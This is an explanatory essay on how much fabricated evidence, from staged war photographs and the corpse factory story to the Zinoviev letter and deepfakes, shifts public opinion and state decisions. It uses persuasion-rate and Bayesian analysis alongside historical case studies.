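# How much fabricated evidence shifts public opinion and state decisions

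## What fabricated evidence is and how its effect is measured

Fabricated evidence is material made or staged to look like proof of something that did not happen. Examples include forged letters, doctored photographs and testimony from witnesses coached to describe invented events. The newest variety is the deepfake, an image, recording or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show a real person or event falsely. Governments, political parties, newspapers and private hoaxers have all used fabricated evidence to win public support or to push a state into a particular act.

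The effect of fabricated evidence is hard to measure, especially on state decisions. To study public opinion, researchers can show a fake to some people and not to others, then compare their answers. But nobody can rerun a government's decision without the forged document, and the records of what ministers thought at the time may stay closed for decades.

### What counts as fabricated

In 2018 someone altered a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she appeared to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, acknowledge that a viewer could take the image as a satirical comment on gun control, but the people who spread it presented it as real. The image is fabricated evidence because it was both altered and presented as real.

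The most common kind of misleading picture is a genuine one presented as something it is not. Claire Wardle, in *The Age of Information Disorder*, calls genuine material recirculated in this way "false context" and reports seeing more of it than of any other category. First Draft's *Understanding Information Disorder* gives many examples, including a Facebook post from the 2018 US midterm campaign that illustrated a "caravan" of Central American migrants with a 2015 photograph of Syrian refugees on the Greek island of Lesbos. Such pictures are a useful benchmark for measuring the effect of forgery. If an old photograph with a new caption misleads as many people as an elaborate forgery would, the forger's skill has added little.

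People also spread falsehoods in good faith. Another picture from 2018, which was retweeted more than 20,000 times, showed a child in a cage. Protesters against immigration policy had staged the scene at Dallas City Hall two days earlier, but the person who posted the picture did not know that. Nobody had fabricated evidence, because the protesters meant the scene as a symbol and the person who posted it made a mistake. Governments make the same kind of mistake when an analyst misreads a genuine radar echo. The Council of Europe's *Tackling disinformation in the global media environment* distinguishes disinformation, which people share knowing it is false and intending harm, from misinformation, which people share without intending harm. A forged letter becomes misinformation when someone who believes it forwards it, but it is still a forgery.

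Fabricated evidence also differs from argument. A speech or a slanted editorial may contain lies, but its audience knows that someone is trying to persuade them, whereas a recording seems to let viewers check for themselves. People trust recordings partly because faking them used to take a lot of money and time, as Axios explained in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), while anyone can make a false statement for free. Research on ordinary campaigning is still relevant because there is far more of it than research on fabricated evidence, and it gives a sense of how often a message of any kind changes a vote.

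### From a fake to an outcome

To change a vote or a decision, a fake must first reach someone, either directly or, as the philosopher Harris notes in *Real Fakes* (2022), through an intermediary. That person must believe it, and the belief must change their attitude, for example from mild approval of a candidate to distrust. The change in attitude must then change how they vote or what they decide.

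In an electorate of one million, a fake seen by 10% of voters reaches 100,000 people. If 40% of them believe it, and 5% of those 40,000 believers change their vote because of it, 2,000 votes change, or 0.2% of the electorate. If all 2,000 switch from one candidate to the only rival, the gap between the two changes by 0.4 percentage points (a move from 50% to 51% is one percentage point). That is enough to change the result only if the election is very close.

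Because the steps multiply, improving one of them can raise the effect only so far. If everyone who saw the fake believed it, the effect would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 points, since the fake would still reach only a tenth of voters and belief would still rarely change a vote. View counts, the figure news stories about fakes most often report, measure only the first step.

The steps also depend on one another, which usually reduces the total effect. The 40% who believe a damaging story about a candidate are likely to include most of the viewers who already disliked that candidate, and the story won't change those people's votes. Timing can raise the total, since a belief that would have faded within a week still has its full effect on a vote held during that week. Chesney and Citron use the term "decisional chokepoints" for short periods when people make irreversible choices, such as the last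 day before an election.

### The persuasion rate

A raw change of one point may come from a weak message that reached everybody or a strong one that reached a few. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of research on voters, consumers, donors and investors, put such results on a common scale, the persuasion rate. It is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already in agreement with it:

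$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

The treated group, T, has more access to the message than the control group, C. The terms $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of each group that show the outcome, such as opposition to the candidate the fake attacks. The terms $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group that received the message. The term $y_0$ is the share that would show the outcome if nobody had received the message, so $1 - y_0$ is the share still open to persuasion.

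Suppose that 51% of people oppose the candidate in a town where a fake has circulated, against 50% in a similar town where it mostly has not. In the treated town 60% saw it. In the control town 10% did, since such things leak. Take $y_0$ as 50%. The difference in outcome, 0.01, divided by the difference in exposure, 0.5, gives 0.02. Dividing by the half of the population that was open to persuasion gives 0.04, a persuasion rate of 4%. (Strictly, $y_0$ is slightly below 50%, because the fake has already moved a few people in the control town. Solving for it gives 49.8%, and the rate still rounds to 4%.)

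The fake in the one-million-voter example has the same persuasion rate. It changed the votes of 2% of the people who saw it, which is 4% of those it could have persuaded if half of the viewers already opposed the candidate. The same persuasion rate can therefore produce a shift of 0.2 points or a full point, depending on how many people see the fake. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by one point, but only 10% of the treated group receives it and 80% of people would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

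The corrected figure is only as accurate as the exposure data. *Blameocracy (2025)*, a study of how political messages that assign blame affect donations, estimates a rate of 0.94% if the messages reached everyone they could have reached, and 9.45% if they reached one person in ten. The change in donations is the same in both calculations. When DellaVigna and Gentzkow lack exposure data, they assume full exposure, so the rate they report is a lower bound.

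The formula also assumes that exposure is random and that the rate is the same for everyone, but people who seek out scandal about a politician are not a random sample. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the rate as the fraction of people who act after exposure, among those who would not have acted without it. A 2023 version of the paper shows that the usual formula does not in general recover that fraction for any group of people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow do not treat the rate as a constant, since it varies with the message and the audience. It is useful for rough comparison, where 4% differs meaningfully from 20% but hardly at all from 5%.

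Most of the inputs come from experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen participants different material and compare their answers. Everyone in the treated group sees the fake, usually without rival news, and answers minutes later, so the method measures belief well but reach and votes poorly. A field experiment randomises people in their ordinary lives, which captures more of the chain but costs more. Studies that record attitudes on different scales often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the middle to above 54% of the others.

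### Prior belief and trust in the source

Much of the difference between viewers who believe a fake and those who don't comes from what they thought beforehand and how far they trust whoever supplied it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these two factors. Its inputs are the viewer's prior belief (how likely the event seemed before the evidence arrived), the chance that such evidence would appear if the event were real, and the chance that it would appear if the event were not.

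Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a minister took a bribe, then sees footage of it. If the bribe happened, real footage would turn up 90% of the time. If it didn't, someone would produce a convincing fake 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 would be true, 180 of them with real footage, and 800 would be false, 40 of them with a fake. Since 180 of the 220 pieces of footage are real, the viewer should now think there is about an 82% chance that the claim is true. If fakes appeared for 50% of false claims, there would be 400 fakes, and the chance would be only about 31% (180 out of 580).

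| Belief before the footage | Belief after, if a fake would appear 5% of the time | Belief after, if a fake would appear 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 4% |
| 20% | 82% | 31% |
| 60% | 96% | 73% |

Even when fakes are rare, seeing the evidence raises a viewer's belief in a claim from 2% to only about 27%, while a viewer who already half-believed it becomes almost certain. The firmest believers in a fake therefore tend to be people who needed little convincing, which is one reason a fake can be widely believed but change votes only slightly.

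The 5% and the 50% are the viewer's own estimates, and they depend on the source. A viewer might choose 5% if the clip came from a broadcaster with a good record and 50% if it came from an anonymous account. If two people both start at 20%, but one uses the 5% estimate and the other the 50%, they end up 51 points apart after watching the same clip. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model to show that different views of a source can be enough to move people's beliefs apart, even if nobody bends the evidence to fit an earlier opinion.

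People do not carry out these calculations, but their judgments come surprisingly close to the results. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) had British participants read short dialogues in which one character passes on a source's verdict on a government policy, then say how far the listener should believe it. The model predicted the average answer in each condition from the participants' own ratings of the source's bias and expertise. In the first study, its largest error was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The country and its parties were fictional, so we can infer little from the result about how people reason when their own side is at stake. The model also predicts that a claim persuades more when it runs against the source's known leaning. A forger who puts damning words into the victim's own mouth or files gains this advantage over an open accuser.

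*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people also lower their opinion of a source who asserts something unexpected, such as a nurse who recommends valium for a cough. The 27% in the table is therefore probably too high for an outlandish fake, because the viewer will also start to doubt whoever passed it on.

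### When real evidence loses its force

Even if the minister did take the bribe and the recording is authentic, a viewer who cannot tell real footage from fake ends at 31% when fakes are common, instead of 82% when they are rare. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. It uses a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability after the signal and the probability before it. On that measure, the footage in the example carries about 2 bits when fakes are rare and about 0.6 when they are common. Fallis compares this to the harmless king snake, whose colouring resembles the venomous coral snake's. Where king snakes are common, a predator learns less from the pattern. Harris goes further and argues that no fakes need exist for this loss to occur, provided that they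 probably would.

Researchers disagree about how far this goes in practice. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, accept that deepfakes produce more false alarms but hold that the threat may still be negligible. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that social norms underpin trust in recordings, and that the long history of photographic manipulation makes deepfakes less novel than they seem. These replies have some force, since ordinary computer users have been able to edit photos convincingly for years, and people still learn things from photographs, presumably because they consider who published them. The drop from 82% to 31% applies to viewers who have only the picture to judge by.

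Someone with something to hide can exploit that doubt. Chesney and Citron named this the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains when audiences are ready to dismiss real evidence as fake. The minister can shift the viewer's estimate from 5% towards 50% just by saying "deepfake", without forging anything. Chesney and Citron add that the dividend grows as campaigns teach the public about deepfakes, and experimenters have since tested this prediction.

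### Why a government is a different audience

Each vote changed by fabricated evidence counts equally, so its effects on an electorate add up. In a government, a handful of people decide, and the result is usually all or nothing. Suppose a cabinet will order a strike once it is 75% sure of an enemy's guilt. A forged document that raises its confidence from 70% to 76% triggers the strike, but the same document may have no effect on a cabinet that is only 30% sure. An average persuasion rate from a survey is almost no help in predicting either cabinet's decision.

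Governments can also check evidence using laboratories, informants and intercepted messages, and can investigate whether the supposed author of a letter was in the city on the date it bears. Not every state has highly capable intelligence agencies, but Chesney and Citron think those agencies are well placed to judge how much weight a possible fake deserves. They see more danger in a fake that inflames the public and so limits what a government can do, for example during a summit. Public pressure can therefore lead a state to act on a forgery that its own analysts did not believe.

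Being able to check evidence helps little if officials don't want to. Those who already lean towards a policy start with a high prior, and the bottom row of the table shows how quickly they become nearly certain. They may also want the evidence to be true because it would win over an ally or a reluctant parliament, which gives them a reason to accept a document without sending it to a laboratory.

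Fabricated evidence can be a cause of a decision or only a pretext, which is evidence that leaders cite to justify a decision they have already made on other grounds. Researchers tell the two apart by estimating what would probably have happened without the fake. In an experiment, the control group shows this. For a state, historians have to reconstruct it from such things as the dates on mobilisation orders, private doubts in the files, and whether the policy survived once the forgery was exposed. The answer is a probability, and it can differ for different parts of one event. A government set on war would have fought without the forged document, but it might have fought later, with fewer allies, or after losing a vote in parliament.

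## Staged war photographs and atrocity stories, 1855 to 1945

In 1855 the British photographer Roger Fenton took two pictures of the same road near Sevastopol, a Russian port that British and French troops were besieging in the Crimean War. One shows cannonballs only in the ditch beside the road, while the other, which became famous as "The Valley of the Shadow of Death", also shows them across the road. Many people consider the second picture one of the first faked photographs, according to The Public Domain Review's *Of Chickens, Eggs, and Cannonballs*.

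The critic Susan Sontag, following the art historian Ulrich Keller, wrote that Fenton had the balls scattered on the road before he took the second picture. The film-maker Errol Morris asked how anyone could tell which picture came second. Half of the historians he consulted agreed with Keller, and the other half thought soldiers had cleared the road to reuse the balls, which would make the empty road the later picture. Morris travelled to the spot with borrowed cannonballs and studied the shadows, but could not determine the order from them. Then Dennis Purcell, an optical engineer, noticed that five small rocks on the slope sit lower in the picture with balls on the road. Rocks roll downhill, so that picture came second, and whoever moved the balls probably kicked the rocks loose.

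So Sontag was right about the order, but Fenton's motive is less clear. Morris pointed out to Lawrence Weschler in *Errol Morris, Forensic Epistemologist* (2012) that Fenton kept both pictures and exhibited them, sometimes side by side, which a hoaxer would be unlikely to do. The bombardment was also real. Fenton wrote that shot and shell "lay like a stream at the bottom of the hollow", in a passage that the photography site Luminous-Lint reproduces from the Getty Museum. At most, viewers were wrong about where some of the balls lay that day. The title could have misled them more, because Tennyson had used the phrase in his poem about the Charge of the Light Brigade, and Fenton's publisher attached it to a place several miles from the charge.

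Sontag thought that captions largely determine what a war photograph proves. She gave the example of Serb and Croat propagandists in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, who handed out the same pictures of dead children, each blaming the other side. Morris disliked much of Sontag's writing but agreed with her here. He told Weschler that the text around a picture has far more influence than moving a cannonball.

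### The body at Gettysburg

On 6 July 1863, three days after the Battle of Gettysburg ended, Alexander Gardner and his assistant Timothy O'Sullivan photographed a young Confederate soldier lying dead near the rocks called Devil's Den. They then moved the body to a stone wall between two boulders, leaned a musket against the wall and photographed him again. Gardner titled the second photograph "Home of a Rebel Sharpshooter".

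The caption in Gardner's 1865 book was much more misleading than the rearrangement. The US National Archives curator Bruce Bustard explains in *The true story behind the Gettysburg sharpshooter* that Gardner described a marksman who died slowly, thinking of his family, and claimed that the body and the gun were still there in November. In 1961 the illustrator Frederick Ray pointed out that the photographs show the same corpse in two places. In 1975 the historian William Frassanito matched the photographs to the modern terrain and estimated that the photographers had moved the body 40 yards, which he later revised to 72. A sharpshooter was unlikely to carry that kind of gun, and neither an unburied body nor a rifle would have lain undisturbed for four months.

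In 1998 the artist James Groves argued for the reverse order, with the soldier dying at the wall. He relied on an artillery captain's account published in 1899. Scott Fink, writing for HistoryNet, answers that Gardner's story was well known by then and that the captain probably fitted his memory to it.

Gardner wrote that his picture of a dead soldier in Devil's Den showed "the blank horror and reality of war". It was truthful in that respect, since a young man had died there, but Gardner invented his identity as a sharpshooter and his lingering death. The picture can have had little influence on support for the war, because *Harper's Weekly*, which had a national readership, printed it only in 1865, after the fighting had ended. Nobody could have measured how Fenton's or Gardner's pictures affected public opinion, because national sample polling did not begin until the 1930s.

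### Capa's falling soldier

The French magazine *Vu* published Robert Capa's picture of a Spanish militiaman falling backwards in September 1936, two months into the Spanish Civil War. It attracted little attention until the American magazine *Life* printed it in July 1937 with a more specific caption, which described the picture as capturing the instant a bullet in the head felled the soldier on the Córdoba front. In *Robert Capa el fotógrafo comprometido* (2023), the photography scholar José Manuel Susperregui compares the two captions and credits *Life*'s wording with much of the picture's success. Nobody knows who wrote either caption. Capa had sent his film to Paris undeveloped and was absent when *Vu* chose the pictures.

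The argument that Robert Capa's "The Falling Soldier" was staged starts with a page of *Vu* that a British journalist rediscovered in a Paris library. Below Capa's picture, the page shows a different man who has fallen on the same square metre of ground. The framing is almost identical, and the clouds have barely moved. Susperregui concludes that the camera stood on a tripod while the men took turns pretending to die.

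Susperregui also found where the photograph was taken. Capa's defenders had placed it at Cerro Muriano, where a battle took place on 5 September 1936. Susperregui joined three of Capa's pictures into a panorama and found that its hills did not match the view there. He then sent one of the pictures to town halls across the province, and a school pupil who hunted in the area recognised the landscape as Espejo, about 50 kilometres to the south. The Hispanist Sebastiaan Faber reports in *Truth in the Making* (The Volunteer, 2010) that there is no record of fighting at Espejo while Capa was there. Susperregui compared the hills with a modern photograph and found that Capa's camera had tilted by ten degrees, which makes flat ground look like a slope where soldiers are charging.

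Capa's biographer Richard Whelan argued that comrades dragged the first man's body away and that the second was shot while kneeling to help. Others suggest that the first man was posing when a real bullet hit him. The Bronx Documentary Center holds that there is no conclusive proof of staging, while Susperregui claims to have proved it beyond doubt. Susperregui's claim is too strong, since finding the hillside does not show what happened to the man. Staging still seems much more likely, because it explains both pictures, while Whelan's account requires two deaths on one spot within minutes, at a place with no recorded battle.

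The photographer's identity is also in dispute. In September 2026 Radiocable's *La foto más icónica de la Guerra Civil* reported the historian Fernando Penco's claim that Gerda Taro, Capa's partner, took the picture. Penco's evidence is that the original negative was square, while Capa's Leica produced rectangular ones. Susperregui agrees that the negative was square but thinks Capa was using a second camera.

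Faber argues that even if the soldier in Capa's photograph got up again, this would change almost nothing about our view of the war, because the first viewers knew that hundreds of Spaniards were dying in the same way every day. That holds for the question of whether people were dying in Spain, but *Life* presented the photograph as one particular man's death, and on that point it probably misled its readers. How many of them thought differently about Spain as a result is unknown because nobody tested it.

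### Two flags in 1945

On the morning of 2 May 1945, Yevgeny Khaldei, a photographer for the Soviet news agency TASS, climbed onto the roof of the Reichstag in Berlin with a flag made from red tablecloths. LFI's *Yevgeny Khaldei* (2014) recounts that the fighting had already moved elsewhere and that the soldiers who raised the flag for him were re-enacting a victory. Officials in Moscow noticed that one soldier had a watch on each wrist, which suggested looting. Khaldei scratched out one watch with a needle and later darkened the sky and added smoke, according to Amusing Planet's *World War II's Other Iconic Photo* (2018). The retouching is easy to demonstrate because the second watch is visible in the original print.

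Soviet troops had in fact taken the Reichstag. Removing the watch matters more than adding the smoke, because the watch suggested looting, which the Soviet authorities wanted to hide. Some later accounts hold that the object was a compass. Khaldei did not deny the changes when asked about them. He replied that it was a good photograph and historically significant, then asked for the next question, according to the Bronx Documentary Center.

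Associated Press photographer Joe Rosenthal did not stage his photograph of six Marines raising the American flag on the Japanese island of Iwo Jima on 23 February 1945, but he also took a posed group portrait of more than a dozen men. A few days later, someone on Guam asked him whether his picture was posed. Rosenthal thought the question was about the portrait and said "Sure". The correspondent Robert Sherrod heard a version of the story and cabled his editors in New York that the flag-raising was staged, according to WW2 on Deadline's *Joe Rosenthal and the flag on Iwo Jima* (2021).

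A Marine cameraman standing beside Rosenthal filmed the flag going up, Time notes. Sherrod admitted his mistake, but the rumour was still circulating fifty years later, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. If the picture misled anyone, it was by seeming to show the moment of victory. It shows the second flag the Marines raised that day, and the battle lasted another month.

### The Bryce Report

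British propaganda about German crimes in the First World War relied more on testimony than on pictures, and it began with real crimes. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer later counted about 6,500 civilians killed by the German army as it advanced through Belgium and northern France in 1914. Many died in mass shootings, which German commanders justified by claiming that civilians had fired on their troops.

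The British government appointed a committee under Lord Bryce, a respected historian and former ambassador to the United States, to examine the reports. The committee published its findings in May 1915, a few days after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*. It drew on about 1,200 statements, mostly from Belgian refugees, which barristers had taken down without putting the witnesses under oath. The committee did not question the witnesses itself. Alongside well-founded accounts of shootings and burned towns, it printed stories of mutilated children and public mass rape that later investigators could not confirm. The committee was wrong to give these stories the authority of an inquiry, but many were probably rumours that frightened people had come to believe, so the report is a doubtful example of fabricated evidence.

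Wellington House, a secret propaganda bureau set up in September 1914 according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, distributed the report abroad, mainly in the United States. Nobody measured how many Americans it persuaded. The United States stayed neutral for almost two more years, so the report was not enough to bring it into the war. In the 1920s, when critics of wartime propaganda attacked the lurid stories, many readers stopped believing in the mass shootings too.

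### The corpse factory

The story that the Germans were boiling down their own dead soldiers for fat had much less truth in it. It began as a rumour, and *100 years of Fake News* (Clarke, 2017) describes soldiers at the front joking that German margarine was "corpse fat". On 17 April 1917 *The Times* and the *Daily Mail*, both owned by Lord Northcliffe, printed the story as fact. According to *The Times*, German troops stripped their dead, wired them into bundles of three or four and sent them by rail to a factory near the Belgian border. The story had already appeared in a Shanghai newspaper, the *North China Herald*, and a Belgian one, according to Spartacus Educational's *Black Propaganda*.

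The German "corpse factories" existed, but they processed dead animals. The name in the reports, *Kadaververwertungsanstalt*, contains *Kadaver*, which in German normally means an animal's carcass. Germany denied the story. The British government said that it had no evidence either way, but Lord Robert Cecil, a Foreign Office minister, remarked that there was "nothing incredible" in the charge, given Germany's other conduct. His remark helped spread the story, according to Today I Found Out's *Germany's WWI Corpse Factories* (2024). Real killings in Belgium had made Cecil readier to believe the charge on weak evidence.

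The story held up until October 1925, when Brigadier-General John Charteris, the wartime head of British army intelligence in France, spoke at a club in New York. *Gruesome War Story*, a press dispatch in Papers Past, quoted him as saying that he had switched the captions of two captured photographs, one of dead horses, to turn opinion in China against Germany. He also mentioned a forged diary, but another dispatch held by the National Library of New Zealand reported that a search of the war museum in London did not find one. Charteris denied the remarks when he got home. That December the British foreign secretary told Parliament that he accepted Germany's denial.

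Who started the German corpse factory story is still uncertain. Hugh Pollard, who worked for the military propaganda section MI7, also took credit for it, according to a 1970 recollection by his cousin quoted in the BBC's *The corpse factory and the birth of fake news*. Both confessions look like boasting, and they contradict each other. *The German Corpse Factory* (Neander, 2013) calls the story the "master hoax" of British propaganda, although it may have started as a mistranslation or a joke that officials were happy to leave uncorrected.

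The story probably had little effect on state decisions. The United States had declared war eleven days before the London papers ran it. China declared war in August 1917, but it had already broken off relations with Germany in March over submarine attacks on shipping.

### True reports of the Holocaust

In December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned Germany's extermination of Europe's Jews. The next month the pollster Gallup told Americans that two million Jews were said to have been killed, and asked whether this was true or "just a rumor". Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Policy During WWII* reports that 47% thought it true, 29% thought it a rumour and 24% had no opinion. Of those with an opinion, 62% believed the report, which was true and which their own government had confirmed.

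By late 1944, three in four Americans now believed that the Germans had committed mass murder, according to Gallup's *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans are true* (1944), but their estimates of the number of victims were far too low. Gallup notes that just under a quarter of those who answered believed more than a million people had died, when the Nazis and their collaborators had murdered well over five million Jews. The rise from 47% to three in four is only a rough guide to how much belief grew, because the earlier question asked about two million Jews and the later one did not.

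Neander and Randal Marlin, whom the BBC article cites, argue that the corpse factory story encouraged people to doubt the first reports of the Holocaust. The Nazis contributed by using the story in the 1930s as proof that the British lied. None of the polls included a question about why people doubted the reports, so they cannot show how much of the disbelief came from the 1917 story. The 1944 answers suggest another cause as well. Most people accepted that the murders had happened but underestimated the number, probably because nobody had experience of killing on that scale. People who dismissed the reports as propaganda would be expected to reject them outright, though distrust may still have lowered the estimates.

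The clearest evidence linking the corpse story of the First World War to later disbelief comes from inside the British government. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that reports of gas chambers reminded him of that story, which he called "a grotesque lie". Days later, at Britain's suggestion, the Allies removed a reference to gas chambers from a declaration on German crimes in Poland, citing insufficient evidence. Cavendish-Bentinck also doubted the reports because he thought that Poles, and Jews even more so, exaggerated German atrocities to stir up the Allies.

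## Forged documents and planted evidence, 1924 to 1945

### The Zinoviev letter

On 25 October 1924, four days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* printed a letter that seemed to come from Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International (Comintern), the Moscow body that promoted revolution abroad. The letter told the Communist Party of Great Britain to agitate in the armed forces and to get sympathisers in the Labour Party to fight for two new treaties with the Soviet Union. Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government, Britain's first, had negotiated the treaties, which opened the way to a loan. The *Mail*'s headline was "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters".

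The text came from the Riga station of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Riga sent a translation on 2 October, and it reached London on 9 October, the day after MacDonald's government lost the vote that led to the election, according to The Spectator's *The Zinoviev Letter*, a review of a book by the historian Gill Bennett. The Independent's *Official*, a report on Bennett's earlier inquiry for the Foreign Office, says MI6 passed the letter to other departments with a note calling its authenticity "undoubted", although nobody at MI6 had tried to check it. On 24 October the Foreign Office learned that a newspaper had a copy and would print it the next morning, according to an inquiry document at The National Archives. Officials sent the Soviet embassy a protest in the name of MacDonald, who was away and had not signed it. Two hours later they released the protest and the letter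 to the press. Voters therefore read the letter alongside what looked like the Labour government's confirmation that it was real.

Bennett, then the Foreign Office's chief historian, investigated the letter in 1998 with access to British intelligence files and some Russian archives. She concluded that White Russians, anti-Bolshevik exiles who were angry about the treaties, probably forged it. They had a forging ring and the contacts to circulate its work. Zinoviev had a reason not to write such a letter that autumn, because Moscow wanted the loan and was holding back on agitation in Britain. Alistair Lexden, a Conservative peer and historian, quotes an official finding that a White Russian spy, Ivan Pokrovsky, "may well have" forged it with the knowledge of British intelligence officials in Riga. Bennett's essay in Engelsberg Ideas, *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, is more cautious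 and holds that nobody can prove who wrote it. Nobody has produced the original, so there is no signature or paper to test.

The forged Zinoviev letter was convincing because it resembled his genuine ones. British Online Archives (2024) quotes Bennett's remark that Zinoviev "wrote letters like this all the time", and officials who had read dozens of them had little reason to be surprised by another. The forgery did damage because of when it appeared.

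Who leaked the letter is also uncertain. According to Lexden, Donald im Thurn, a former MI5 officer, told Conservative Central Office that the letter existed and was promised £10,000 in return. The Independent lists other suspects, including two intelligence officers and a Foreign Office official with heavy debts from currency speculation. The 1924 inquiry found no support for the claim that a department had leaked the letter. Bennett found no evidence of an organised conspiracy by MI6, MI5 or the Foreign Office, but she thinks some individuals in London were willing to give the letter to Labour's opponents without knowing or caring whether it was forged.

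### The letter and the election result

Labour lost 40 seats and the Conservatives won a huge majority, with 412 or 413 seats by most counts. The Churchill Project's *The Zinoviev Letter and 1924 “Red Scare”* (2024) quotes a count of 419, which probably includes Winston Churchill and other allied candidates who stood as "Constitutionalists".

| Party | Seats, 1923 | Seats, 1924 | Vote share, 1923 | Vote share, 1924 |
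|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 258 | 412 | 38.0% | 46.8% |
| Labour | 191 | 151 | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Liberal | 158 | 40 | 29.7% | 17.8% |

Many Labour supporters blamed the letter. Lexden quotes a Labour lament that "the women were frightened" and that speakers "felt paralysed". According to the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*, Zinoviev's denial reached the Trades Union Congress on 26 October, which left three days to spread it. Nearly every voter could have heard of the letter, since the *Mail* sold almost two million copies a day and its editor gave the text to rival newspapers.

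But Labour won about a million more votes than in 1923, partly because it put up candidates in 87 more constituencies. Most of the voters who deserted their party were Liberals. *Lloyd George and the Electoral Decline of the British Liberal Party*, a statistical reanalysis of the period's elections, finds that local Liberal parties were in sharp decline before the result. The Conservatives had reunited after a split over free trade, and Bennett thinks they "were always going to win". The Conservatives had also accused Labour of serving Moscow throughout the campaign and in several by-elections before it, so the letter added to an existing red scare, and only for the last four days.

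A rough calculation supports Bennett. Suppose the letter reached every voter and persuaded 10% of those who would not otherwise have voted Conservative, more than twice the 4% rate in the worked example earlier. Even if all of them would otherwise have voted Labour, the Conservatives would still have led without the letter, by about 6.9 million votes to 6.5 million. The letter more likely drew voters from the Liberals, as Lexden believes, which would have enlarged the Conservative majority without costing Labour many votes. The size of that shift is unknown because there were no opinion polls. MacDonald was furious about the letter but did not blame it for the defeat.

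Some historians have argued since the 1960s that the letter mainly damaged relations between Britain and the Soviet Union. The new Conservative government announced that the letter was genuine and dropped the treaties, but it would very probably have dropped them anyway, because the Conservatives had campaigned against them from the start. Churchill, who became chancellor of the exchequer, wrote days after the election that proof of forgery would make "not the slightest change" to his view of Soviet intentions. On 14 November he recommended to the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, that Britain use the letter as grounds to withdraw recognition from Moscow, but the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, did not act on this. Britain broke off relations only in 1927, after police raided a Soviet trading company in London. The letter made a hard line easier to defend, but there is little sign that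 it changed any minister's mind.

The Zinoviev letter had its longest-lasting effect on people who thought it was fake. Labour politicians have cited it in every decade since as proof that the establishment cheats, and the Foreign Office has investigated it twice. Bennett regards Labour's suspicion as an attempt to find someone to blame for its defeat. But the suspicion had a basis, because officials and Conservatives had used a document that nobody had checked.

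### The staged attack at Gleiwitz

On the evening of 31 August 1939, an SS squad led by Alfred Naujocks posed as Polish insurgents and seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border. They broadcast a short message in Polish and left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. Other SS men staged raids along the border that night and left dead concentration camp prisoners in Polish uniforms as evidence. For details of the radio station raid, historians rely heavily on a statement that Naujocks gave to Allied investigators in 1945.

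The raid did not cause the invasion of Poland, because Hitler had signed the attack order around midday, hours before Naujocks went in. He had first set the invasion for 26 August but postponed it at the last moment, after Britain signed an alliance with Poland and Italy declined to join the war. On 22 August he had told his generals that he would provide a propaganda reason for starting the war and that it did not need to be plausible. In his speech to the Reichstag on 1 September he cited fourteen border incidents the previous night, three of them serious, but did not name Gleiwitz.

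The audience for this pretext was mainly German, and there is little evidence of how Germans reacted. No independent pollster could work in Nazi Germany, so historians use diaries, secret reports on morale and the notes of foreign correspondents. The American correspondent William Shirer found Berliners apathetic on the first day of the war, with none of the cheering crowds of 1914. Three weeks later he had yet to meet a German who saw anything wrong with the destruction of Poland. It seems that most Germans did not want a war but blamed Poland for this one.

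The Gleiwitz raid can have contributed only a little to that acceptance. The raiders failed to broadcast their message on the main programme, so only listeners nearby could hear it. Most Germans learned of the attack from their newspapers, which had printed stories of Polish cruelty to the German minority for months. Many Germans had also resented the Polish border since 1919, which made a Polish attack easy to believe. The raid did not keep Britain and France from declaring war on Germany on 3 September.

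### Roosevelt's secret map

On 27 October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told Americans in a radio address that he had a secret map made by Hitler's government. It showed South America divided into five vassal states, one of which included the Panama Canal. The United States was not yet at war, but it was arming Britain, and the US Navy was clashing with German submarines in the Atlantic. When asked the next day to publish the map, Roosevelt refused, saying that this would expose its source.

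The map came from British Security Coordination, the British intelligence office in New York, which wanted to bring the United States into the war. Ivar Bryce, who worked there, later claimed the map was his idea. It is uncertain whether British forgers drew it from scratch or altered a genuine German map. It is also not known whether Roosevelt believed it was genuine. Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, had warned colleagues in 1941 that British intelligence was trying to exaggerate the danger in South America, so there was doubt inside the government.

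The public response was easier to measure than in 1924 because American pollsters were by then asking about the war every few weeks. Through the autumn of 1941, only about a quarter of Americans favoured declaring war on Germany, although around two thirds thought defeating Germany mattered more than staying out. Neither figure clearly jumped after the speech. Americans heard the map described but never saw it, and many already expected Hitler to turn towards the Americas if he won in Europe, so the speech could do little to change their minds.

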